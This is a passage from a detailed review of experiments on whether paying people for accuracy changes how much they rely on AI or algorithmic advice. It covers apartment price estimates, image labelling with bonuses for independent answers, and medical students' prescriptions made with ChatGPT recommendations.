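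The tournament prize in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment had no meaningful effect. But the prize was worth less than a penny per table on average, so the two experiments do not clearly conflict.

### More effort and more reliance, but similar accuracy

Participants who could earn more for accurate estimates also worked longer. With the plain AI description, performance pay added about 6 seconds to the time people spent on a first estimate, and the tournament added slightly less. Neither clearly changed the time they spent on the final estimate, after they had seen the advice. Haduong and Smith found a similar pattern with hotel reviews, where most of the extra time also came before the advice.

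With flat pay, people who expected advice spent almost 6 seconds less on a first estimate than people who got no advice. Performance and tournament pay together added about 5 seconds to the first estimates of people with advice, nearly making up the difference. This fits the effort-based explanation, since people worked less when they expected help and more when they were paid for accuracy.

People worked harder on their first estimates, but with the plain AI description, neither performance pay nor the tournament measurably improved them. This result fits the older account of unproductive effort. However, the extra effort did not replace reliance on the algorithm, since people then moved further away from their own estimates.

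The extra time does not seem to explain the extra reliance either. With the plain AI description, performance pay added 24 seconds to the total time on the first apartment but only about 4 seconds on each of the last five, and those 4 seconds could be due to chance. Performance pay still raised weight of advice by 0.09 on the last five apartments.

The table below shows how average error differed from that of people who had flat pay and no advice, in the paper's own units. A more negative number means greater accuracy. The figures combine Greiner and colleagues' separate estimates for the first apartment, the next four and the last five. Those estimates adjust for age, sex, education and nationality.

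| Pay | No advice | AI only | AI and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | −25.4 | −25.6 |
| Performance | −2.0 | −26.1 | −26.4 |
| Tournament | −6.2 | −26.1 | −27.2 |

Advice reduced error by about 25 points, but among people who had advice, the type of pay changed error by less than 2 points. An early abstract by Greiner and colleagues reported that incentives improved performance with and without the algorithm. The abstract of their 2024 working paper reports only that incentives increased effort and reliance on the algorithm, and the supplement to the published article describes the effects on final error as mostly not statistically significant.

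Pay may still have improved accuracy by an amount too small to detect. Among people who received advice, giving it full weight was associated with an error about 3.3 points lower than giving it none. At that rate, an increase of 0.1 in weight should reduce error by only about 0.3 points, while the estimated effect of pay is uncertain by about a point in either direction. The 3.3 figure may be too low, because people with especially poor first estimates may also rely most on the advice.

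Greiner and colleagues suspect that differences between participants hid the benefit. When they recalculated the final estimates as if everyone in the same group had given the advice the same weight, performance pay reduced error by about 1.5 points, but the tournament still had no clear effect. Another calculation assumed that everyone in a group had made the same first estimate for each apartment. In that one, performance pay helped only with the plain AI description, and the tournament helped only when the description mentioned experts. These calculations make it plausible that performance pay helped a little, but they are weak evidence because the actual estimates show no improvement.

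On apartments 2 to 5, the tournament reduced error by about 10 points among people without advice but made almost no difference among people with the plain AI advice. In the puzzle and fact-checking experiments, people without an AI also did better when they were paid for accuracy.

### A better average with worse mistakes

Using the algorithm more was sensible in this task. Greiner and colleagues predicted the true price from the algorithm's figure and a person's first estimate together. If the algorithm's figure was $10 higher, the true price was about $8.50 higher on average. If the first estimate was $10 higher and the algorithm's figure was the same, the true price was only about 50 cents higher. By these numbers, people should have given the advice a weight above 0.9.

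That recommendation is about the average apartment. On some apartments the algorithm must have been further from the true price than the participant was, and the published measures do not show how pay affected participants' estimates in those cases. Weight of advice counts a move towards a bad figure the same as a move towards a good one, and average error combines the effects of both.

Suppose ten apartments each cost $100 a night, and a person's first estimate for each is $140. The algorithm's estimate is $110 for eight of them, which is good advice, and $180 for the other two, which is bad. The table compares her errors if she gives all the advice a weight of 0.5, if pay raises that weight to 0.6, and if pay makes her more selective.

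| | 0.5 on all advice | 0.6 on all advice | 0.65 on good advice, 0.40 on bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the eight apartments with good advice | $25.00 | $22.00 | $20.50 |
| Error on the two apartments with bad advice | $60.00 | $64.00 | $56.00 |
| Average error | $32.00 | $30.40 | $27.60 |

When the weight she gives the algorithm's advice rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on every apartment, her average error falls by $1.60, because good advice is four times as common as bad. But she also accepts more of the algorithm's mistakes. She moves further towards the two bad figures, and her error on those apartments grows by $4.

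Whether this is an improvement depends on how pricing errors affect the landlord's income. A landlord who loses a little money for each dollar of error is better off, but one who gets no bookings when the price is more than $60 too high is worse off, because the two overpriced apartments stand empty.

In the last column, the person's weight also averages 0.6, but she gives more weight to good advice and less to bad. An experimenter who saw only the average weight could not distinguish her from someone who had raised her weight on all advice. Her lower average error would help distinguish them, but the apartment experiment could not measure the effect of pay on error precisely enough for that.

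There is some evidence that people tend to treat all advice alike. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarizes the papers published with the apartment experiment in *Management Science*, describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) on predicting demand. Participants averaged their own prediction with the algorithm's in a fixed proportion, whether or not they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. As a result, they relied on the algorithm too much when they had such information and too little when they did not.

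If pay only raises that fixed proportion, it increases acceptance of both good and bad advice. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which inputs the algorithm considers helped them judge when to depart from it. In the apartment experiment, the description that mentioned experts also listed the model's inputs, which did not include photos. A participant who noticed an unusually luxurious apartment in the photo could have realised that the model might price it too low. But participants' first estimates added very little information to the algorithm's predictions, so such insights were probably rare or unreliable.

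To find out how pay affected the use of advice, researchers could separate the apartments where the algorithm was closer to the true price than the participant's first estimate from those where it was further away. They could then compare weight of advice across pay groups within each set. This comparison would need care, because a group with better first estimates would have more apartments in the second set.

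### Why did the older studies find the opposite?

The older and newer studies differ in many ways, and no experiment reproduced both results by changing a single feature. There is direct evidence for or against some of the possible reasons for the different results, but others are conjecture.

If participants in the older studies thought they could beat the rule and those in the newer studies thought the algorithm was better, pay should have made the first group rely less on the advice and the second group rely on it more. Greiner and colleagues measured overconfidence after the task, which allows a partial test of this idea. Performance pay raised weight of advice by 0.15 among participants who were not overconfident and by 0.08 among those who were. The smaller effect on overconfident people fits the idea, but the difference could be due to chance. More importantly, pay did not make the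 overconfident group rely less on the advice.

That result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which anyone who overrates her own ability responds to pay by ignoring the algorithm. It does not rule out a narrower version, in which pay reduces reliance only among people who think they are better than the algorithm. A person can overrate her own estimates and still think that a model trained on thousands of listings will do better, so a general measure of overconfidence may not identify the people who think they are better than the model.

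Performance pay increased reliance on the algorithm regardless of how well people knew Vienna, how much experience they had with Airbnb, or how familiar they were with the task. The increase was about twice as large among people familiar with the task (0.13) as among those unfamiliar with it (0.06), although this difference could also be due to chance. If experience made paid participants confident enough to try to beat the algorithm, the increase should have been smaller in the familiar group.

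Pay also did not clearly change what people thought of the algorithm. Participants with performance pay rated its credibility only 0.2 points higher than those with flat pay, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tournament raised the rating by 0.4 points, which is weak evidence of an effect. But people in both the performance-pay and tournament groups reported using the algorithm about 8 points more than those with flat pay, who reported roughly 47 points.

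This combination suggests that pay changed how people acted on a favourable opinion they already held, perhaps by making them less willing to favour their own numbers. But participants rated the algorithm only after finishing the task, so their ratings could also reflect how it had gone.

Changing beliefs directly is another way to get people to use a rule more. In *Education increases decision-rule use* (2022), Neumann and colleagues studied education and incentives together and reported that education makes people use decision rules more.

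#### Feedback

Feedback could explain the difference if seeing a rule fail makes paid people want to beat it. In related experiments, feedback affected reliance, but not always in the same direction. In *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice*, people played rock-paper-scissors with an algorithm's help. They tended to underuse its recommendations, particularly after early errors, and relied on it more after early successes.

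Feedback about people's own decisions can instead make them rely on an algorithm more. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also reports that when Dargnies and colleagues (2024) told managers how well they had done at hiring, the share who delegated to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. An experiment that shows people both their own errors and the algorithm's could therefore increase or reduce reliance, depending on which errors stand out.

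*Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* proposes that repeated decisions, clear feedback and pay may together reduce overconfidence and so make people more willing to use an algorithm. That is plausible, but the effect of pay cannot be isolated when all three are combined. Greiner and colleagues varied pay and the description of the algorithm but not feedback, so their experiment does not show whether feedback would have reversed the effect. Feedback remains a conjectured explanation for the conflict with the older studies.

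#### What people knew about accuracy

A stated accuracy rate might also matter. People who learn that a formula is right 70% of the time also learn that it fails in three cases out of ten, and they may try to find those cases. Telling them only that a model uses thousands of listings doesn't give them a failure rate to act on. In the apartment experiment, the description that mentioned experts explained how the model worked and what data it used, but gave no accuracy rate.

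The same figure could have the opposite effect on someone who had assumed the formula was right only half the time. To test this, researchers would need to vary both pay and whether they state the accuracy rate. The apartment experiment did not do this, and this explanation is also conjecture.

#### The type of task

With a numerical estimate, a person can use the algorithm without giving up her own view. She can move 60% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and still feel that the answer is hers. She can't compromise like this with a rule that sorts cases into categories, so if she wants her own judgment to count, she has to override the rule at least some of the time. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly, which supports part of this explanation. The chance to compromise might also change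 the effect of pay, but this is conjecture.

Tasks also differ in how much a departure from the best answer matters. An estimate that is $5 off is nearly as good as an exact one, while an override on a yes-or-no case can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, studied the severity of penalties for departing from the best decision in a repeated task. Incentives improved performance when the penalties were lenient, but not when they were strict. This shows that the severity of penalties can change the effect of pay, but the participants had no algorithmic advice, so it doesn't show that severity explains the results of the studies of algorithmic advice.

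The tasks may also differ in which choice takes the least effort. In the older studies, people had a decision rule in front of them and could apply it without thinking about the case. In the apartment task, people made their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's figure, and they could keep that estimate without further thought. If pay makes people try harder, it could lead them to depart from the rule in the older studies and to reconsider their own estimate in the apartment task. Both results would then fit the effort-based explanation. However, pay barely changed how long participants took over their final estimates, so there is little sign that they thought harder about the advice.

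#### Gains and losses

The way pay is described can also affect people's willingness to use an AI. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarizes several experiments by Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) in which participants chose whether to delegate a task. They preferred human help when rewards were framed as gains, but became more open to AI help when poor performance was framed as a loss. The shift appeared at different pay levels and on both simpler and more complex tasks.

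This is direct evidence that framing affects delegation, which the penalty experiments with hotel reviews could not provide. Framing may also have contributed to the opposite results for decision rules and apartment prices, but that is only conjecture. Greater openness to AI does not protect people from its mistakes. Someone who delegates a whole task because she fears a loss no longer compares the AI's answers with her own, so she accepts the wrong ones too.

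## Can people be paid to rely on their own judgment?

In most experiments so far, participants earned the same for a correct final answer whether they worked it out themselves or copied it from an algorithm. Holstein and colleagues propose paying extra for correct answers that people reach on their own. When they tested such a bonus, participants accepted the AI's advice much less often, but many seem to have entered the AI's answer by hand to collect the bonus.

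### A bonus that cancels the effort

In the accept-or-solve model, a person accepts advice that is less accurate than her own answer if the difference isn't worth the effort. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus θ (theta), which she receives only if she solves the case herself and gets it right. Accepting pays the same as before, but on average solving now earns her:

P_H × (γ + θ) − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

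She accepts the advice when accepting pays at least as much as solving, which gives the rule:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) ÷ (γ + β)

She collects the bonus only when she is right, so it is worth θ × P_H on average. If this average value equals the effort cost λ, the fraction is zero and she accepts only advice at least as accurate as her own answer. This requires a bonus of θ = λ ÷ P_H.

Suppose again that solving a case costs her 5 cents of effort and she is right 80% of the time. A correct answer earns 10 cents, and there is no penalty for a wrong one. The bonus that would offset her effort on average is 5 ÷ 0.8, or 6.25 cents per correct answer.

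| Bonus θ | Lowest P_AI she accepts | Average earnings from solving, minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 3 cents |
| 5 cents | 0.70 | 7 cents |
| 6.25 cents | 0.80 | 8 cents |
| 7.5 cents | 0.90 | 9 cents |
| 8.75 cents | 1.00 | 10 cents |

If the advice is right 70% of the time, she will solve the case herself for any bonus above 5 cents. Without the bonus, she would do so only if the ordinary reward rose from 10 cents to more than 50 cents. But the bonus can't be much larger than 5 cents, because above 8.75 cents she turns down even advice that is certain to be right.

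The bonus can also change the behaviour of someone who overrates the AI. If she thinks it is right 90% of the time, no increase in the ordinary reward will make her solve the case alone, but a bonus above 7.5 cents will. She still believes the AI is better, but solves the case herself because doing so pays more. So even if a bonus for independent answers makes people accept less advice, that does not show they had accepted advice to save effort.

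The right bonus differs from person to person and from case to case. Someone who would get a hard case right only half the time, for example, needs a bonus of 10 cents for a correct answer to make up for 5 cents' worth of effort. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that an employer can rarely observe what the effort costs people or how accurate they are when they work alone.

### Three ways to pay for 30 images

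Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people in the United States, in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to sort 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's label and its confidence, which was very low, low, high or very high. They could accept the label or click to classify the image themselves, which opened a second screen with the 16 categories. The second screen didn't show the AI's label, but they had just seen it.

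The first group earned £0.06 for each correct answer. The second earned £0.03, plus a fixed bonus of £0.03 if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third group also earned £0.03 per correct answer, but their bonus was £0.06 and applied only to the 15 images on which the AI's confidence was below 50%. Everyone could earn up to £1.80 on top of a £1 fee.

Participants earned 6 pence for solving an image correctly, both with the fixed bonus and without any bonus. The fixed bonus changed their incentive only by halving the pay for accepting correct advice.

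The researchers chose ten images on which people usually did better than the AI, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which the two did about equally well. The selection implies that the AI was wrong on all of the first ten and right on all of the second ten. Accepting the AI's label on the first ten is therefore overreliance, and rejecting it on the second ten looks like underreliance.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
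|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the label, people usually better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted the label, AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted the label, about equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| Accuracy, people usually better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy, AI better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy, about equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
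| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses reduced acceptance of wrong labels, but they reduced acceptance of correct labels by much more. Even without a bonus, people accepted only 22% of the labels on images where people usually do better than the AI. They could see the AI's confidence, which probably helped them spot many of its errors, so there was little overreliance left for a bonus to prevent.

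### How reliable are the differences?

Holstein and colleagues report that all the differences from the no-bonus group in acceptance and accuracy are statistically significant, but the test results do not fit the size of the experiment. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, with a *t*-value of 5.04. Each group would need nearly 7,000 people for an effect that small to produce a *t*-value that large. With 60 per group, the *t*-value would be about 0.5, well within the range of chance.

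The analysis gave more weight to participants whose results were treated as more precise, and the test may have counted that extra weight as extra participants. If the published effect sizes are right, a rough recalculation supports the fall in acceptance of correct labels under both bonuses and the fall in overreliance under the targeted bonus (0.45 standard deviations). The smaller fall in overreliance under the fixed bonus (0.27) and all the changes in accuracy could be due to chance.

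The weighting also affects the headline acceptance rates, which are 50.5% without a bonus, 13.0% with the fixed bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. With the fixed bonus, the overall rate is lower than the rate for any of the three sets of images, which an ordinary average could not be. The method gives the most weight to people who accepted nearly everything or nearly nothing. Simple averages across the three sets are 48%, 21% and 33%, so the bonuses still had a large effect, but a smaller one than in the headline rates.

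### Taking the bonus for the AI's answer

With the fixed bonus, participants could earn 6 pence instead of 3 for a correct label by clicking to solve the image themselves and then choosing the label the AI had already shown them. Holstein and colleagues call this gaming. Participants chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer at a rate of 17% without a bonus, 45% with the fixed bonus and 32% with the targeted one.

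These figures include honest agreement. A participant who recognised a dog in the image and saw that the AI had labelled it a dog might solve the task herself to earn the bonus. The rules allowed this, and some participants described doing it. The 17% without a bonus must be mostly honest agreement, since copying the label by hand earned nothing extra. The increase to 45% could come from copying or from people who agreed with the label and would otherwise have accepted it. Either way, the employer pays a bonus for an answer the participant would probably have given without it.

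For images on which the AI did better, much of the apparent underreliance seems to have been only a change in which button people clicked. Acceptance fell from 73% to 30% with the fixed bonus, but accuracy did not fall. Based on the published rates, the accuracy of people who chose to solve these images was about 30% without a bonus and about 77% with the fixed one. A bonus of 3 pence can hardly have made them that much better at the task, so most of them were probably giving the AI's answer, whether they had copied it or agreed with it.

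The targeted bonus gives people less reason to copy. The next table shows the average earnings per image, in pence, from copying the AI's label by hand and from solving the image honestly. It uses the accuracy the researchers aimed for in each confidence band and assumes that an honest solver is right half the time.

| AI's confidence | AI's accuracy | Fixed bonus: copy | Fixed bonus: solve | Targeted bonus: copy | Targeted bonus: solve |
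|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 12.5% | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Low | 37.5% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| High | 62.5% | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Very high | 87.5% | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

With the fixed bonus, copying the AI's label pays best when the AI is confident, because the label is then usually right. The targeted bonus is removed from those images and kept on ones where the AI is usually wrong, so people are more likely to earn it by looking at the image themselves.

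This may explain why accuracy on images where people usually did better rose by 7 points with the targeted bonus but not with the fixed one. Participants with the targeted bonus solved more of these images themselves and got about two-thirds of those right, about the same share as people without a bonus. Participants with the fixed bonus also solved more themselves but got only 57% right. Some may have copied the wrong label, and others may have hurried.

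Participants with the targeted bonus did 1.3 points better than those with no bonus on images that carried a bonus, and 1.0 point better on the rest. Only the first difference was significant, which Holstein and colleagues give as another reason to credit the targeting. But the two gains are too similar to show that the bonus worked only where it applied.

### What the bonus costs

The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Participants who had it reported a higher mental workload and finished about two fewer images than people without a bonus. Multiplying the number of images finished by overall accuracy gives about 15 correct answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus, 16 without a bonus and 17 with the fixed one. An employer who needs many images sorted quickly would not have gained from the targeted bonus, but one who needs fewer mistakes per image might have.

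The researchers set the fixed bonus so that participants who solved as many images as possible, at an assumed 20 seconds each, would earn as much as those who accepted every label. But participants with this bonus finished so many images that they could have spent at most about 14 seconds on each one they solved. At that speed, the same formula gives a bonus of about 1.7 pence instead of 3. Some of the speed must have come from copying, so solving an image without copying may have taken longer, but the bonus was probably too large.

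The time limit also makes it hard to apply the results to the effort of thinking. It was meant to make extra effort reduce people's earnings, but people without a bonus finished 25 of the 30 images on average, so many of them probably finished all 30. Anyone with time to spare lost no earnings by looking longer at an image. The experiment had no group without a time limit, so it does not show how large a bonus would be needed to make up for people's dislike of mental work.

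The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the cut in ordinary pay, because both bonus groups earned £0.03 per correct answer instead of £0.06. A fourth group paid £0.03 with no bonus would have shown whether the lower rate alone changed people's behaviour.

### Could a better rule prevent copying?

An employer who pays for accuracy needs to know only whether an answer is correct, but one who pays a bonus for independence also needs to know where the answer came from. In this experiment, the only evidence was which button the participant clicked, and anyone could click "solve" after reading the AI's label.

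One remedy would be to show only the AI's confidence until the participant has chosen between accepting and solving. She could then not copy the label, but she also could not use it as a suggestion to check against the image, which may be easier than starting from nothing. Another remedy would be to ask for a first answer before showing the advice and pay the bonus on that answer. This would reward independent work but leave her free to switch to wrong advice afterwards.

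The targeted bonus also depends on calibrated confidence, meaning that answers the AI gives with 30% confidence are right about 30% of the time. Holstein and colleagues adjusted their AI's confidence scores to calibrate them, and warn that such adjustments work better for some models and fields than for others. If an AI gave wrong answers with high confidence, people would not be offered the bonus in the cases where they most need to override it.

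Even perfectly calibrated confidence measures only how likely the AI is to be right, but the value of human effort also depends on how likely the person is to be right. The experiment's rule offers no bonus for an image on which the AI is 60% confident, even if nearly everyone can recognise it.

### Prescribing one drug or two

In some professions, the way people are paid already affects how they use advice. A doctor who earns a fee for each treatment has a reason to prescribe more than the patient needs, whatever the AI recommends. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) tested how pay and AI advice affect this overtreatment among 120 medical students in Wuhan.

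Each student answered 20 practice questions for China's medical licensing exam. Each question described a patient and listed five drugs. Students knew that only one was correct but could prescribe two, and the researchers counted any second drug as overtreatment. Students first chose alone, then saw a recommendation and explanation from ChatGPT 4.0 and chose again. A random draw decided whether the first or second choices counted for pay.

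The researchers assigned 40 students to each of three kinds of pay:

- Flat pay was 3 yuan per question, whatever the answer.
- Pay per treatment was 2 yuan for one drug and 4 yuan for two, whether or not they were correct.
- The penalty scheme paid 6 yuan for the correct drug alone, 4.5 yuan for the correct drug with an incorrect one, 1.5 yuan for one incorrect drug and nothing for two.

Better choices also led to larger donations to a charity for children with cancer, so even students with flat pay had a reason to care about accuracy.

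Each cell in the table gives the result before and after students saw the AI's advice. An answer counts as accurate if it included the correct drug.

| | Flat pay | Pay per treatment | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtreatment | 24.3% → 16.0% | 58.1% → 42.9% | 26.0% → 9.8% |
| Accuracy | 56.3% → 77.3% | 67.3% → 82.5% | 66.1% → 77.5% |
| Correct drug alone | 41.1% → 64.3% | 24.3% → 45.3% | 48.3% → 69.1% |
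| Decisions changed in line with the advice | 48.9% | 47.3% | 48.1% |

Students prescribed two drugs more than twice as often when the second one earned them money. From this difference, Wang and colleagues estimate that money accounted for 57% of the overtreatment under pay per treatment. The extra drugs also raised measured accuracy, because two drugs are more likely than one to include the right one.

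Overtreatment fell under all three schemes after students saw the AI's advice. In relative terms, it fell most with penalties, by 62%, compared with 34% for flat pay and 26% for pay per treatment. The evidence that penalties strengthened the AI's effect is weak, because the difference from flat pay only approached statistical significance. The AI recommended just one drug, so a student could stop overtreating by copying the recommendation without thinking about the patient.

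Before the advice, students who faced penalties were about 10 points more accurate than those who received flat pay. Differences between the students may explain some of this gap, because the penalty group was further along in its studies and the gap was no longer significant after adjusting for ability and other characteristics. After the advice, the two groups were equally accurate.

The way students were paid did not noticeably change how often they altered a prescription to match the AI more closely. They did so in about half of their decisions under each form of pay. The paper's abstract describes this as about half of the participants, but the figures in the last row are shares of decisions.

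All the students chose a second time after seeing the advice, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. A later experiment with practising physicians avoided this problem. According to Wang, Wei and Xue's 2024 registration of that trial, some physicians would see AI advice and others would not. *AI Support Reduces Unnecessary Treatment and Improves Accuracy* (2025), a summary on HealthManagement.org of the published results, reports that advice reduced overtreatment and improved accuracy among 196 physicians under all three kinds of pay. Overtreatment fell most with flat pay, so the students' larger fall with penalties may not be a general pattern.

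### Did the medical students accept wrong advice?

The published student results do not separate correct from wrong advice, so a changed decision could be a corrected mistake or a good prescription that the student gave up. But the overall figures show that students must have accepted most of the AI's mistakes.

ChatGPT was right about 74% of the time on the full question bank. With flat pay, only 4.7% of students' final prescriptions left out the drug ChatGPT recommended, compared with 2.4% under pay per treatment and 3.2% with penalties. If ChatGPT was also wrong about 26% of the time on the students' questions, they included at least 82% of its wrong recommendations with flat pay, 91% under pay per treatment and 88% with penalties. These are minimums because they assume students left out the recommended drug only when it was wrong.

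These are minimum figures, so they do not show which kind of pay led to the most overreliance. Overreliance was at most 100% with flat pay and at least 88% with penalties, so penalties can have reduced it by at most about 12 points in this sample, and they may have increased it. Some students kept the correct drug and added the AI's wrong one, which is less harmful than replacing it.

Accepting so much of the advice may have been reasonable, because the AI was more accurate than the students on their own. Always prescribing the AI's drug would have earned the charity about 6.4 yuan per question. The students' final choices earned it between 6.1 and 6.5 yuan, so their own judgment added almost nothing.

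A later experiment by some of the same researchers does separate the AI's correct and wrong recommendations. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students answered questions from the same bank. They divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs before and after seeing the AI's advice, and earned more for putting a higher probability on the correct drug. Some students saw only the recommendation, and others also saw the AI's reasoning.

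Seeing the AI's reasoning raised students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Students who saw the reasoning for a wrong recommendation changed their beliefs as if the AI were right 79% of the time, when its accuracy was 73%. All the students in the earlier experiment had seen an explanation with the advice, which may have made its errors more convincing. Khanna and colleagues paid everyone under the same rule. Their experiment therefore shows that people can still accept wrong advice when accuracy earns them money, but not whether they would have accepted more of it on flat pay.

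## Why are the effects often small?

Long before studies of AI advice, psychologists and economists tested whether money improves judgment and often found that it made little difference. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared people with no, low or high performance pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay helped most with tasks that depend on attention and persistence, such as memorising lists and clerical work, and it worsened performance on a few tasks.

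Camerer and Hogarth chose many of the studies because they already knew of them, so their count is only a rough guide. They also cite a more systematic analysis by Jenkins and colleagues, in which most of the 41 studies of output found that people produced more when they earned more for it, but six studies of the quality of work found only weak effects. Resisting wrong advice concerns the quality of work, so a small effect would not be unusual.

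There is much less research on pay and AI advice. Holstein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the role of incentives in such work was largely unexplored and that they knew of only one earlier study that had varied the reward for a correct decision. They overlooked the maze experiment from 2023 and the hotel review experiment from 2024.

### Bonuses too small to pay for the effort

A bonus below the break-even stake gives people no reason to check advice. The prize for checking emissions figures was worth less than a penny per table, which was probably well below that stake.

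*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses of different sizes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay. Workers received 50 cents to proofread an article to which the researchers had added 20 spelling errors. Some could also earn a bonus of 5 cents, 50 cents or $1 if they found at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. The 5-cent bonus did not improve their work, but the larger ones did. On average, each extra dollar of bonus led workers to find 1.4 more errors.

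The basic fee was meant to come to about $6 an hour, so 5 cents pays for half a minute of work. Among workers with no bonus, those who spent half a minute longer found only about 0.2 more errors.

A tiny bonus may even be worse than none. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which college students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. Compared with students who got no bonus for correct answers, those offered a large enough bonus did better, but those offered a very small one did worse. One explanation, which some psychologists dispute, is that a token payment makes people take less pride or pleasure in doing well. This might help explain why people judging hotel reviews were worse at resisting wrong advice when they lost 10 cents per error than when they had flat pay.

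Bonuses seem to matter less above a certain size. In the studies that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, introducing performance pay changed average behaviour more often than increasing it did. The maze experiment compared 50 cents with 1 cent. Because 1 cent is almost nothing, the experiment was closer to a test of introducing pay than of increasing it.

### A month's income for a correct answer

If low stakes were the main problem, a very large bonus should solve it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some could earn 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) for a correct answer, and others could earn 13,000 shillings ($130), more than the median student's monthly income.

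The students had no algorithmic advice. They worked on several kinds of problem on which people tend to make the same mistakes:

- The Cognitive Reflection Test has puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, like those in Shaw and Nave's experiment.
- Base-rate problems ask, for example, how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer if 1% of the women screened have it. The answer to the version they used is about 8%, but most people give a much higher figure.
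- Card problems ask which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "all the even-numbered cards are green on the other side".

The base-rate and card problems each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one. In the intuitive card problem, for example, participants had to decide which customers in a bar to check for under-age drinking.

| Problem | Extra time with the $130 bonus | Correct with the $1.30 bonus | Change with the $130 bonus, in percentage points | Largest gain consistent with the data |
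|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Cards, intuitive | 28% | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

The last column gives the upper limit of each 95% confidence interval. The true limits may be somewhat higher, because Enke and colleagues assigned stakes to whole sessions but calculated the uncertainty as if they had assigned stakes to each student separately.

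Students responded to the larger bonus by taking 39% longer across all the tasks, including one on anchoring. But their accuracy rose significantly only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where they still got about half the answers wrong. Sixty-eight researchers and students with a background in experimental economics had predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by about 25% on average compared with the smaller one.

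Unaided accuracy rose by 22 points in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. In Nairobi, making the bonus a hundred times as large raised accuracy on similar puzzles by only 10 points. The participants and puzzles differed, but the smaller gain in Nairobi makes it more likely that feedback, rather than the bonus, produced much of Shaw and Nave's gain.

Camerer and Hogarth expected feedback and pay to work best together. They doubted that pay would have much effect on people who never learned how good their earlier decisions had been.

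### People who already try hard on flat pay

A bonus has little effect if people are already doing their best. Camerer and Hogarth point out that people who volunteer for experiments are probably more willing than most to make a mental effort. An employee who checks an AI's output all day may be less willing, so a bonus could have more effect at work than in an experiment.

Workers on flat pay may also already have a financial reason to do well. On Mechanical Turk, whoever posts a task can reject poor work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating. To test whether this matters, Ho and colleagues told some proofreaders that they would receive the basic fee if they found just one error. Among workers offered no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it. Those without it had apparently worked harder because they were afraid of losing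 their fee.

Workers' worry that their work will be rejected can hide part of a bonus's effect. Among workers without a guaranteed fee, a $1 bonus for accuracy led to 1.3 more errors found. Among those who could earn the bonus, the guarantee made no significant difference. If it made none at all, the bonus led workers with a guaranteed fee to find about 2.8 more errors, more than twice the increase without the guarantee. Experiments on AI advice may also underestimate the effect of accuracy pay if participants on flat pay worry that the researchers will reject careless work.

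Still, this reason cannot explain every small effect, because fact-checkers, hotel reviewers and the students in Nairobi all seem to have spent longer on their answers when they were paid more for accuracy, so they had not been working as hard as they could before. AI advice may also make people less motivated from the start. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues in which working with AI often improved performance but could also reduce intrinsic motivation.

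### Effort that does not improve the answer

Ho and colleagues found that bonuses improved work on two tasks but not on two others. They then checked whether workers without a bonus who took longer did better.

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Did a $1 bonus help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | Yes, 0.42 more errors found per minute | Yes |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
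| Transcribing handwriting | No clear relationship | No significant effect |
| Transcribing speech | No clear relationship | No significant effect |

Workers without a bonus already got 95% of the handwritten words right, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the words right in the speech task, which left more room. But the researchers had chosen speakers with heavy accents, and a person who cannot make out a word may gain little by listening again.

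Comparing faster and slower workers is only a rough test of whether effort helps, because they may differ in other ways. A skilled worker may be both fast and accurate, which would hide the benefit of taking more time. But the comparison is cheap, and Ho and colleagues recommend that employers make it before deciding whether to offer a bonus.

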